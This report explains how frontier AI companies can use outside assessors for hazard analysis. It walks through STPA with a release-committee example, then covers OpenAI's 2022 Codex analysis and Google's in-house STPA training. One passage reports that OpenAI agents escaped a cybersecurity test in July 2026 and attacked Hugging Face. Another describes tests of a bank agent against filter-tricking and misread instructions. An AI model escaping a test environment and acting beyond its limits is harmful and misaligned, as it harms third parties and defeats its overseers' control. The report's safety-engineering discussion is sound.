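# Hiring Outside Organisations to Analyse the Hazards of Frontier AI Companies

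## What hazard analysis is and how a company can buy it from outside

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause serious harm and how each could come about. Engineers do it for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants, preferably before building them. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples), face the same task for their own work. They can assign it to their own staff or bring in an outside organisation, an assessor, to write, guide or check the analysis. The better choice depends largely on what the work requires of the people who do it.

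### Losses, hazards and safety cases

In safety engineering, "loss" and "hazard" have fairly exact meanings. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a loss as damage to something people value that those people find unacceptable, such as a death, a polluted river or a leaked secret. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, whether a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant kills anyone depends on the wind and on how near the next city is. The plant's engineers may control neither, but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard they work on.

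A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hazard analysis provides the list of dangers that the argument must address. If the list omits a danger, the argument can wrongly conclude that the system is acceptably safe, even if each step is sound.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has this dependence built in. A risk report sets out the risks of an AI company's models and why the company considers them acceptable. Anthropic's report addresses misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend, in eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would. The seventh is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The other claims can only cover threats that somebody thought of, so the argument depends a good deal on the seventh.

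A hazard analysis is a search for ways a company could release a dangerous model even if it follows all its rules. It is easy to confuse with a model evaluation or an audit. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can give a novice working help with a pathogen. An audit checks whether a company followed a rule or a standard. If a company's policy requires a committee to meet before each release, the committee can use an evaluation to learn what the model can do, and an auditor can check that the committee met. A hazard analyst would look for ways the committee could meet, follow every rule and still let a dangerous model out.

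### How the companies describe finding risks

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out their approach to severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger protection. The thresholds are based on threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

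Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, looked at the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The companies mentioned using workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting to develop their threat models, but none described a systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius argues that without one, a company cannot be very sure it has found every important hazard, because it has no good way to check how many of the possible hazards a workshop covered.

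Those frameworks dated from 2024 and 2025, and some have since been rewritten. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, requires more documentation. Every three to six months the company has to publish a Risk Report with its criteria for choosing threat models, its evidence about what its AI models can do, the protections in place and the remaining risk. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues and, usually, trusted outsiders criticise it, and the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether it is adequate. The experts must state their criteria, but the policy does not prescribe a procedure for finding threats.

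OpenAI also starts from threat models. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union and includes a section on input from external experts. The company said that its older *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. Under that older framework, OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and an internal group of leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews and approves each threat model. Google DeepMind, in the version of its framework that METR compared, sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. Which paths are foreseeable depends on who looks for them and how they search, and structured methods exist to improve that search.

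Threat models also differ in what they analyse. A threat model typically starts from an ability of the AI model and traces how it could lead to harm. It mostly leaves out the company's own committees, deadlines and reporting lines, although Anthropic's policy does cover malicious insiders and the monitoring of AI systems that the company uses internally.

### STPA through one example

Hazard analysts use several structured methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work out how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team looks for deviations from what the designers intended. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Engineers have used it in aviation, rail and car-making, and at Google for software services.

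Analysts think about control because an accident can happen even when every part does its job. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors in the legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software treated that signal as touchdown and stopped the engines 40 metres up. No part had broken, but the people who wrote the software requirements had left out the false signal, which engineers expected.

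Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, in every comparison. The claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed the method and they cite workshop presentations as evidence. Mylius, who tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company, acknowledges that other systematic methods might have led to similar results.

STPA has four steps. Suppose an AI company has a release committee that can *hold the release* of a new model. A hold keeps the model from customers until the committee lifts it.

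The analysis begins with losses, and with the hazards that lead to them. For this company a short list might read:

- L-1: People die or suffer injury because of how someone uses the model.
- L-2: Attackers do serious damage to computer systems with the model's help.
- L-3: Customers who depend on the service suffer serious harm to their own work.
- H-1: A model is in public service without safeguards that match its abilities (leads to L-1, L-2).
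- H-2: Customers have no working version of the service (leads to L-3).

Wording a hazard correctly takes practice. "A powerful model is in public use" is not a hazard, because the company exists to bring that about. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" for the same reason. "The testers overlook a result" is a cause, and naming causes this early narrows the search. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, such as "every model in public service must have safeguards that match its abilities". An outsider who knows the method can help with the wording, and can even supply a draft list from an earlier project. But a consultant cannot choose the losses, because the company, its customers and its regulators must decide what they refuse to accept.

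The second step is the control structure, a diagram of who directs each part of the system and what information comes back. A first sketch, in words, might be:

| Who controls | What they can order or do | What they hear back |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Set the launch date; overrule the committee | The committee's decisions; sales forecasts |
| Release committee | Hold the release; lift the hold; order more tests | A one-page summary of the tests; the launch schedule |
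| Evaluation team | Test the model | Full test results |
| Deployment team | Open the model to customers; withdraw it | Usage logs; reports of misuse |

An entry in the table means only that a channel exists. The order may be ignored, and the report may be false. Even so, drawing the structure can immediately expose faults, such as a controller who lacks the information to choose well, or information that reaches only people who can't act on it. In this example, the committee sees a summary while the full results stay with the evaluation team. Suppose someone in sales also mentions that large customers get new models two weeks early, through a channel that the deployment team does not run. The committee's order to hold a release would not stop those customers from getting the model.

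Knowledge of the company matters most at this step. The method requires little more than starting at a coarse level and separating orders from information. But the early-access channel won't appear on any organisation chart, so the analysts need someone who knows about it and is willing to talk. Leveson and Thomas report that on most industrial projects the team spends most of its time learning how the system works, about a quarter on "what if" questions that nobody had considered before, and relatively little on learning or following STPA.

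In the third step the analyst takes each order in turn and looks for conditions in which it would lead to a hazard. The result is a list of unsafe control actions. An order can be unsafe in four ways, and for "hold the release" they could give:

1. *Missing.* The committee does not hold the release when tests show that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon and that the filter for such requests is unreliable (H-1).
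2. *Given when it does harm.* The committee holds the release when the new model contains the repair for a serious weakness in the model that customers are using now (H-1).
3. *Mistimed.* The committee holds the release only after the deployment team has opened the model to customers (H-1).
4. *Too short or too long.* The committee lifts the hold before anyone has retested the repaired filter (H-1), or keeps it in force past the date on which the old model shuts down (H-2).

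A hold that causes harm is easy to miss because holding looks cautious, and an analyst who thinks of it only as a safeguard would leave that line empty. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. An analyst who has worked through them for every order has at least looked in every category, which no one can claim after an open discussion, but may still have missed something within a category.

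The condition in each entry has to be a fact about the world. "The committee releases the model because it thinks the filter works" describes a belief, which belongs in the next step. An entry also has to stay in even if a safeguard already exists, because STPA is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas warn that a system's designers sometimes take the exercise as a challenge to the quality of their work, and argue that the design already rules an action out. Outsiders have less to defend but know less about the system, so a mixed group is best for this step. It needs staff who know that the old model has a shutdown date, and somebody with no stake in the release process who will insist on writing down the awkward entry.

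The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about or how a sound order could fail to take effect. For a human controller, the analyst looks at poor decision rules, bad orders from above and false beliefs, and traces the false beliefs to reports that were wrong, late, misread or missing. The following is one organisational scenario for the missing hold.

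> The evaluation team reports, in forty pages, that the model gives usable help with a biological weapon and that the filter lets some of the requests through. The launch manager, whose bonus depends on the launch date, cuts the report to one page, which lists the biology tests as "complete". The manager means that the tests have run, but the committee takes it to mean that the model passed. The head of evaluation does not sit on the committee and never sees the page. One member has doubts but does not raise them, because the chief executive overruled the committee's last hold within a day, and the committee does not hold the release.

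In this scenario, nobody broke a rule and every test ran, so an audit might well find nothing wrong. The remedies are organisational too. The head of evaluation could report to the committee in person, and the committee could treat the lack of a recorded pass as a reason to hold the release. In a scenario of the other type, the committee does hold the release, but large customers still get the model through the early-access channel.

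An outside analyst would have to learn almost all the facts in that story from people inside the company, including the bonus, the two meanings of "complete" and the overruled hold. Skill in the method means knowing to ask about them, and it seems to matter a good deal. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, a set of slides on this step, Thomas (2023) proposed a more formal procedure, partly to help new practitioners "who may get stuck" and to make the analysis depend less on who does it. Both aims suggest that results had varied with the analyst.

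The analysis produces a set of scenarios and constraints without probabilities. Critics may find that subjective, but Mylius argues that expert judgement may be the most suitable basis for frontier AI, because the data are sparse and the possible harms severe. The links between entries still help a company set priorities. If it cares most about deaths, it can follow L-1 to H-1 and its unsafe control actions, and leave the others for later.

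### Four ways to bring in an outsider

STPA requires two kinds of knowledge, which different people usually have. Knowledge of the method is easier to acquire. Mylius thinks someone already working in system safety could learn enough for a pilot study within a few weeks. A company that wants outside help can combine the two kinds of knowledge in four ways.

The company can have the assessor write the analysis from documents and interviews. This takes the least staff time, but the assessor has to learn about the whole company second-hand. In the example, the assessor finds out about the launch manager's page only if somebody thinks to mention it. Leveson and Thomas do not favour analysis by a separate group, and consider STPA most useful as part of the design work.

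The assessor can instead teach the method and guide the company's staff through it. Leveson and Thomas call this person a facilitator, a role borrowed from HAZOP. The facilitator helps to choose the scope, may draft the first losses and hazards, divides up the work and checks the results for gaps. In one of their examples, a factory was introducing a new automated process. The facilitator was a master's student from MIT who knew STPA but little about the process, and the rest of the eight-member team were senior specialists who knew the system but not STPA. The team finished in three weeks and spent about 300 hours in total. The whole group met only twice, for less than three hours each time, and the facilitator did the rest alone or with individual experts. An AI company is a different sort of system, so the figure is a rough guide at best. Still, if the head of evaluation and the launch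 manager both took part, they might well notice the two meanings of "complete" early.

A third option is for the company to do its own analysis and have the assessor review it. Anthropic provides for outside review of its Risk Reports, which are broader than an STPA. The company asks reviewers to comment within 30 days on whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. Review is quick, but it is poor at catching omissions. The reviewer reads what the company wrote, which will not include the launch manager's page unless staff had already seen the problem. A structured analysis makes the reviewer's job a little easier, since an order with no entry in one of the four categories stands out.

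The assessor's staff can also work inside the company, with access to its systems and employees. This is called an embedded assessment. They could attend the committee's meeting and compare the forty-page report with the single page the committee is given. But they would also work every day alongside the people whose work they judge, and see more confidential information than most companies like to share.

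Hiring a specialist firm gives an AI company trained hazard analysts, whom it may not have on its own staff. Outsiders also notice things that insiders have stopped seeing. Regulators and the public have more reason to believe a result from someone with nothing to gain by it, and the company's engineers can get on with other work. However, outsiders know less about the system, and the company may withhold confidential information that would improve the analysis. An assessor who depends on the company's fees has a reason to please it. Staff may treat an outside report as somebody else's opinion and not act on it. Contracts, clearances and interviews also take time, which can delay a release or leave the analysis out of date when it arrives.

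Mylius suggests that language models could do part of an STPA analysis, because the method breaks the work into small, documented tasks. Anthropic's Risk Report already includes a review by its own model, Claude, of the misalignment assessment. If models come to supply much of the skill, companies may hire outsiders mainly for credibility, which a company's own model is badly placed to provide.

### What companies have disclosed buying

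Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside commission, neither of which is a hazard analysis. The first is a review of Risk Reports. It is compulsory when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in governing the company, asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Since April the trust has also had to approve the choice of reviewers, according to the version history (Anthropic, 2026). The second is a roughly yearly audit in which a third party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The policy expressly limits this audit to procedure.

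It is harder to establish whether any frontier AI company has hired a consultancy for a full STPA, HAZOP or FMEA. Anthropic's rules for Risk Reports mention none of the three, and Mylius found no systematic method in the earlier frameworks. This is weak evidence that no company has done so, because frameworks state policy rather than list contracts, and a company would be likely to keep a consultant's report on its weak points private. Mylius recommended that companies name their hazard analysis method in their frameworks so that third parties could better judge their claims about risk. At least one public hazard analysis did involve an outsider. OpenAI worked with an outside safety engineer to write its 2022 analysis of Codex, its code-writing model, though the analysis covered only that product.

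## OpenAI's Codex hazard analysis of 2022, written with an outside safety engineer

OpenAI's analysis of Codex, a language model that wrote computer code, is an early published hazard analysis of a large language model. OpenAI made Codex by further training a GPT model on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store their work. A related version powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (July 2021) reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short Python problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. They also discussed the risks of releasing Codex. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) set out the method behind that discussion in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

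### Khlaaf's position at OpenAI

The first author, Heidy Khlaaf, had a background in safety-critical software. A profile by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation where Khlaaf now works, lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants and a doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software meets its specification.

Khlaaf came from outside the AI industry, but she worked at OpenAI when she did the analysis and had left by the time the papers came out. The AI Now Institute describes her as a senior systems safety engineer at the company from late 2020 to mid-2021, and a footnote in the paper reads "Work done while at OpenAI". The paper's first page lists OpenAI as the employer of the other four authors, Pamela Mishkin, Joshua Achiam, Gretchen Krueger and Miles Brundage, but gives only "UK" for Khlaaf, which makes the paper look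 like a collaboration between a company and an independent expert.

The terms of Khlaaf's work for OpenAI do not appear to be public. Her job title and the footnote suggest that OpenAI paid her, but not whether she was an employee or a contractor, how much she earned, or how much control she had over publication. She evidently had good access, since the team ran its own tests on Codex. Much of that testing probably took place before the public could use the model, because Khlaaf left at about the time Copilot launched. Of the four arrangements for bringing in an outsider, this is closest to embedded assessment, though it may have been an ordinary job.

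Khlaaf had already worked with some of the people involved. In 2020 she, Brundage, Krueger and many others wrote a long report on how AI developers could make claims that outsiders can verify.

### Testing the model before listing hazards

Hazard analysts normally start with a fair idea of what a system can do. The engineers of a braking system, for example, know what each valve is for and roughly how it fails. Nobody understood Codex that well, so the team evaluated the model first and used the results in the hazard analysis.

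Most tests of code-writing programs at the time checked whether a short function gave the right answer. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted to know how hard a request Codex could follow, and they borrowed their measures of difficulty from formal specification, the practice of describing mathematically what software must do. These measures include how many variables depend on each other and whether the program has to run several processes at once without interference. The team also considered how much detail a request gave, because a vague one leaves the design to the model.

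Codex did well with two or three related variables and struggled with four or more. In short programs it could follow a rule such as never dividing by zero, but it failed every test that required simultaneous processes to work together correctly. It was useful for routine machine-learning code but could not handle a request on the scale of the requirements for an aircraft.

The team described these results cautiously and gave no scores. Changing one word in a request could turn a correct program into a wrong one, so it was hard to be certain what Codex was good at. An expert also had to read and classify the outputs by hand, a limitation that Khlaaf (2022) repeated that December in a summary with the same title.

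### Hazards, severity and probability

The team looked for hazards under six headings: applications, alignment (whether the model does what its user intends), system design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. It compared its approach to a preliminary system hazard analysis, a traditional method that examines a system and then its parts. Unlike STPA, this method doesn't use a diagram of who controls what. The published analysis covers Codex and the product around it, but not the managers and deadlines at OpenAI that would shape the release.

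The usual severity scales would have missed much of the harm that text and code can do, so the team defined four losses of its own for ranking hazards: direct harm, incitement or manipulation, discrimination, and errors with serious consequences. An example of the last is a tool that claims to detect criminals from their appearance. The team rated severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). It combined the two into a rating such as 2B, and each rating required a decision. Three worked examples show how the system is used.

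| Hazard | Rating and decision before controls | Rating and decision after controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile groups use Codex to build weapons or other safety-critical systems | 1E: acceptable with management review | 3E: acceptable with management review |
| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects |
| Codex responds to faulty code with more faults | 2B: unacceptable, stop operations | 2C: upper management accepts or rejects |

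Moving a hazard from 2B to 2C means that management can choose whether to proceed instead of having to stop. That move depends on the difference between "probable" and "occasional", and the team acknowledged that it could not always put numbers on such judgements. The weapons example is also odd. Its controls limited how much people could use Codex and how much nested code it would write, which one would expect to make a disaster rarer. But the probability was already rated at the lowest level, and the severity rating changed instead, from 1 to the less severe 3. Khlaaf and colleagues presented the examples as a simplified sample and left out the full list of hazards for lack of space, so the complete analysis may have been more careful, but readers cannot check this.

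### The most urgent risks and the remedies

The team considered several hazards most pressing. Codex could suggest insecure code, even for safety-critical systems. It could build bias into programs, for instance by assuming that everyone is either male or female. If a programmer's code contained a subtle mistake, Codex might add others. Some of its solutions looked right but did not do what the programmer wanted. People might also trust Codex so much that they stopped checking its code, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel".

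The analysis also covered hazards beyond the product itself. Cheaper machine-learning code could help people who make deepfakes or surveillance tools, and automated programming could displace jobs. It was unclear who would be liable if Codex reproduced licensed code, and American export controls might apply to its use.

Outside tests soon supported the concern about security. Raterink (2021), in *Assessing the safety risks of software written by artificial intelligence*, reported that an early user had found Copilot suggesting code vulnerable to well-known attacks. Khlaaf and colleagues cited a separate study with similar results. Raterink also noted that in OpenAI's own experiments, larger models were more likely to produce bad code when the user's code was bad. If that held, the third hazard in the table would get worse as the models improved.

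The team divided the remedies into those that a developer could use immediately and those that needed research or long investment. The first group included usage limits, filters, usage monitoring, clear documentation and highlighting machine-written code so that programmers would look at it. The second included retraining on carefully chosen data and changing the model's design so that other software could check its output more easily. To choose among remedies, the team recommended keeping the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety gained against the cost. It did not rank the remedies, because their costs and benefits differ between systems, and it did not report which ones OpenAI adopted.

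The authors wrote that it was still an open question how far each remedy would reduce a risk, so the improved ratings in the table are provisional. They were also unsure how widespread use of Codex would affect society, the economy or politics.

The hazard analysis sensibly recommended repeated testing, since a risk might be rated low only because the model couldn't yet do something. According to Raterink, Codex was poor at writing attacks on databases in 2021. Fortune (2026) reported that by February 2026 OpenAI was treating a descendant, GPT-5.3-Codex, as its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk.

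### What joint authorship does to independence

Khlaaf's contribution is easiest to see in the method. The measures of difficulty come from formal verification, and the ratings and the rule for choosing remedies come from safety engineering. The AI Now Institute credits Khlaaf with developing the framework, but the paper names Mishkin as a joint primary author, and it is unclear from the outside who did what. The authors thought such work needed a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law.

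OpenAI had the model, the plans for releasing it and the power to act. Another safety engineer could probably have supplied a similar method, but nobody outside the company could have tested an unreleased model without its permission. The decision rules also let management make the final decision, so Khlaaf could argue that a hazard should be rated 2C and managers could then accept the risk. It is not publicly known whether they did so for Codex.

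Joint authorship probably improves an analysis. The engineer gets to use the model, and staff who know the product can correct mistakes early. People who have put their names to a list of hazards may also be more willing to address them.

A joint paper gives the public weaker evidence than a separate assessment would. OpenAI chose Khlaaf, presumably paid her, and published the paper on its own website. The other four authors worked for OpenAI, whose product they were rating. A reader can't tell whether Khlaaf alone would have rated a hazard higher, or whether the team dropped one that OpenAI preferred not to discuss. There is no sign that either happened, and the authors were frank about Codex's faults. But a joint paper tends to contain only what all its authors accept, whereas the company and the assessor can disagree in public when the assessor writes separately.

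Brundage and Khlaaf, who both worked on the analysis, later criticised OpenAI. In 2025, after leaving the company, Brundage, a former head of policy research there, accused it of rewriting the history of its caution over GPT-2, an earlier model, according to Fortune (2025). Khlaaf has become a much more persistent critic.

### Khlaaf's later arguments

In March 2023 Khlaaf announced a paper, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. In her post, which the profile site upcarta reproduces, she complained that machine-learning researchers take terms such as "safety" and "red teaming" from established fields and misuse them. In an interview summarised in Sumability's *Engineering Director Advises Accountability and Realism in AI Development*, she called for independent assessment of AI systems and asked investors to fund independent auditors. Auditors funded by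 investors would at least not depend directly on the company's fees.

By September 2026 Khlaaf was arguing in *Nature* that AI companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. According to AI Now Institute's *Related Press*, she compared AI companies with those in aviation and banking, which face independent oversight and real penalties. Such oversight is very different from writing the Codex analysis jointly with OpenAI, although the 2020 report had already asked for claims that outsiders could verify.

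Much of Khlaaf's criticism is about ordinary engineering. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told an interviewer that OpenAI had neglected "very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She also objected to describing the models as autonomous, arguing that this lets the company avoid responsibility.

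Khlaaf also rejects predictions that AI will wipe out humanity, arguing that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Her own 2022 ratings were partly guesswork, but they were better grounded than most such predictions because they relied on stated limits of Codex that a further test could disprove. Her argument has a drawback, because hazard analysts have to consider dangers before there is good evidence for them. The 2022 team did this when it listed the weapons hazard, which Codex could not cause at the time.

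### Whether OpenAI kept the method

The AI Now Institute, Khlaaf's employer, calls the Codex framework "a de facto methodology used across AI labs". That is generous, and the companies' published frameworks support only part of it. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all define levels of risk that trigger particular protections. They work in a similar order to the 2022 analysis, testing the model and then deciding what to do about the results. But they might well have arrived at this without the Codex paper.

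The rest of the method is harder to find in later work. OpenAI's later approach sets thresholds within a few categories of severe harm and does not appear to rate each hazard by combining its severity and probability. Bias and excessive trust, which were among the pressing hazards in the 2022 analysis, largely fall outside the threat models common in the industry's frameworks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers a later Codex model, mainly describes protections.

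Thresholds do have an advantage when the evidence is poor, because a company can apply protections without first estimating a probability, which the 2022 method required. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex could fully automate cyberattacks, but as a precaution applied its most extensive cybersecurity protections to date, including automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

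David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches, resigned in October 2026. He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reported that Robinson also wanted the industry to rely on safety experts from those older fields. OpenAI had brought in at least one such expert, Khlaaf, for Codex, but she had left more than five years earlier.

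## How Google learned STPA from outside teachers and in-house experts

OpenAI had Khlaaf's expertise for less than a year. Google started using STPA at about the same time, in 2020, and has continued, so its experience is a better guide to how much expertise the method takes and whether a company should hire experts or train its own. Most of the people involved are site reliability engineers, who keep services such as Google Maps running. They do real hazard analysis, with access to the code and the people who wrote it. But they mainly worry about outages in ordinary software, which are much easier to learn from than the dangers of frontier AI models.

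### The pilot and John Thomas

Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas of MIT presented a pilot study in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, looking for weaknesses in a service's reliability. Google estimated that doing the same work at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

That would be very good value, but the estimate is Google's own, made after the incidents had happened. A cause is much easier to spot in a diagram when the analyst knows how the service broke. In an extreme example, a self-described amateur outsider who writes the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to a costly outage at Amazon's cloud business, using limited public information, and concluded that the method would have exposed the problems in advance. Perhaps it would have, but the blogger already knew which problems to look for.

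Google learned STPA from Thomas, who helped develop the method and co-wrote its handbook. It is unclear whether he was one of the two engineers or only advised them. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) lists both Google and Meta among the organisations he has advised, without specifying the topic. Google still worked with him after it had experienced analysts of its own. In March 2026, he taught a practice session at an MIT workshop with two Google employees, Theo Klein and Garrett Holthaus.

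### Why the courses fell short

Google developed its own STPA training rather than leaving it all to consultants. Holthaus, a technical writer who develops the company's courses, explains why in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, while acknowledging that many consultants teach STPA in person and that plenty of teaching material exists.

The training began in 2021 with a class for 40 people, and Google then ran more sessions based on existing materials. Those materials used examples from other industries, such as the Mars Polar Lander. The engineers found the examples interesting but did not see how they applied to a system made only of software, even though the lander's fault lay in its software requirements.

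Google next tried a two-day workshop on the control structure alone, but it was too short. Software engineers are used to diagrams that show data moving between programs, which can easily have dozens of boxes. A control structure for a Google system usually has 10 to 15, so the engineer has to decide which programs to treat as one controller and which details to leave out. Holthaus found that this takes time, practice and guidance from experts. Each of the seven participants had also brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to comment usefully.

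Google's in-house instructors could not get to know seven systems in two days, even though they could presumably look at whatever they liked. An outside consultant would find this even harder.

The trainers then wrote one-hour classes on each step, which introduced the idea with an example from outside Google and then applied it to a real Google system. They combined all the steps in a three-day workshop. It filled up within days, but only about half of those who registered came, probably because three days is a lot of time. Those who came enjoyed it, but most never tried STPA on their own systems.

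Google responded by offering 30- and 60-minute tutorials, hoping that only the most motivated people would go on to the workshop. It also began making a series of short recordings with homework, so that engineers would fill in templates about their own system as they watched. Holthaus describes the recordings as unfinished and gives no results for them.

The attendance figures may reflect how busy people were as much as how difficult STPA is. Staff at a frontier AI company are probably even busier, so attendance could be a problem there too. Either way, the figures suggest that a company can't acquire the skill just by sending people on a course.

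Google seems to have built its own course mainly because its engineers wanted to see faults in systems like theirs, which an outside teacher would not normally have seen. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss of Google, describes one such fault, which caused a significant outage in 2021. A program cut the computing resources reserved for any service that consistently used less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut. The program waited several weeks before making such cuts so that someone could object, but nobody was notified of this one, and the outage began when it took effect.

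Engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated its cuts, but much less to the information it received. Holthaus reports that examples like this one led people at Google to ask, when they designed a system, what would happen if a neighbouring system sent it bad information. The same lesson applies to AI companies, because a waiting period before a risky step protects people only if somebody knows that it has started.

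### Experts who join the team

Holthaus wanted Google's courses to help developers make a strong start by themselves, so that the work would go faster when an STPA expert joined them. Google did not expect the courses to turn every engineer into an analyst. The experts are Google employees with a lot of practice. According to *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026), one of them, Ruben Barroso, had by 2026 spent five years applying STPA and a related accident-investigation method to dozens of critical systems.

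Klein, who works on Google Maps, described one analysis in a 2025 Google podcast episode, *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*. His colleagues had designed a program to put road closures on the map, and everyone who reviewed the design had approved it. Klein asked the developers for an hour and a half, during which they found about three gaps, and they then asked for another session. Five engineers found seven flaws and spent about 27 hours in total, including the time to correct the design.

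One of the flaws shows what the method can add to an ordinary review. The program was designed to receive a list of closed roads, compare it with the previous list and add any new closures to Google Maps. If a request to add a closure failed, the closure would be on both lists at the next comparison, so the program would not treat it as new and would never try again. Google Maps might then send drivers into a parade that the company had known about for months, even though each part of the program had done what its designers intended.

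This is better evidence than the pilot, because the engineers did the analysis before launch and anyone can follow the flaw on paper. But it doesn't show what five engineers would have found in 27 hours of ordinary review. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) also credits the analysis with preventing a major outage for all users in a region, but that claim is impossible to check.

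They also report that, several times, analysts at Google identified critical flaws weeks before those flaws caused a major outage. If so, the analysts found real dangers without the benefit of hindsight, but the company did not act on their findings in time to prevent the outages. It would help to know how many of the other flaws the analysts identified never caused any trouble.

Some of Google's analyses are larger. Falzone and Sloss say that an analysis usually takes weeks of an engineer's time and that the company has found hundreds of scenarios, whose effects vary widely. But Google's figures mostly describe partial analyses. Klein said in the podcast that his colleagues rarely finish an STPA and usually do about 20% of one, because they have found so much by then. Jeffrey Snover, a senior engineer, considered MIT's version right for a nuclear plant but too absolute for commercial software.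 Google therefore considers how cheaply it can fix a problem when it decides what to do first.

A frontier AI company could match the low cost only by also stopping early. Stopping early is sensible for road closures. If the worst loss is a large number of deaths, the other 80% matters much more, and a company that stops at 20% can't show that it looked everywhere. Mylius argues for concentrating on the most serious hazards first, but that means choosing what to analyse by how bad the loss would be and still drawing a detailed control structure, rather than stopping when the team has enough to do.

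Google has also used STPA to analyse how people work together. Ram and Holthaus (2025), in *STPA for program management*, applied it to a programme that selected training materials on generative AI for the company's divisions. The analysis needed two facilitators who knew STPA as well as the programme's owner, and the three met for about an hour a week over four months, around 50 hours of work in all. They modelled leaders, the training team and the divisions' representatives as controllers, and found that the divisions took part unevenly. The remedy was stronger support from leaders, who in turn needed better reports on progress. A programme like this is closer to an AI company's release committee than mapping software is. Ram and Holthaus's advice to other managers included finding an STPA expert.

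By March 2026 Google's staff were doing this work for other companies too. *The intersection of STAMP/STPA and Chaos Engineering* (2026), a presentation by Google cloud engineer Yury Niño, analyses a client's AI agent that could make transactions in a bank's systems. Niño combined STPA with chaos engineering, in which engineers deliberately disrupt a system to see how it responds. In one proposed test, a user tells the agent "If I save $500 this month, I'll buy that $2,000 laptop", and the agent should not treat this as an instruction to buy the laptop. The presentation describes the tests but does not report how the agent performed.

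Two of Niño's three hazards are titled "Financial Loss" and "Loss of Service", and the third describes a user tricking the agent's filters. By the handbook's definitions, the titles name losses and the trick is a cause, so it seems that people at a company with years of experience can still make mistakes at the first step. Niño listed Google Maps, Google Cloud and Waymo, the self-driving car company, as users of STPA, but not Google DeepMind, which builds the company's frontier models. A slide is weak evidence of who uses a method, but it would be odd if the part of Google with the most dangerous technology made no use of experts available to its colleagues in Maps.

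### How much skill is enough

Mylius's estimate that STPA takes a few weeks to learn applies to someone who already works in system safety. MIT FutureTech (*Simon Mylius*) describes him as a chartered engineer with over a decade of experience leading systems engineering teams, and the estimate is probably about right for people with a similar background. Most of Google's trainees were software engineers who had to learn a new way of thinking about safety as well as the steps of the method. In *STPA for Software Systems*, Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) told a conference audience that they would not teach the method in 90 minutes, but that anyone there could learn it "with some support".

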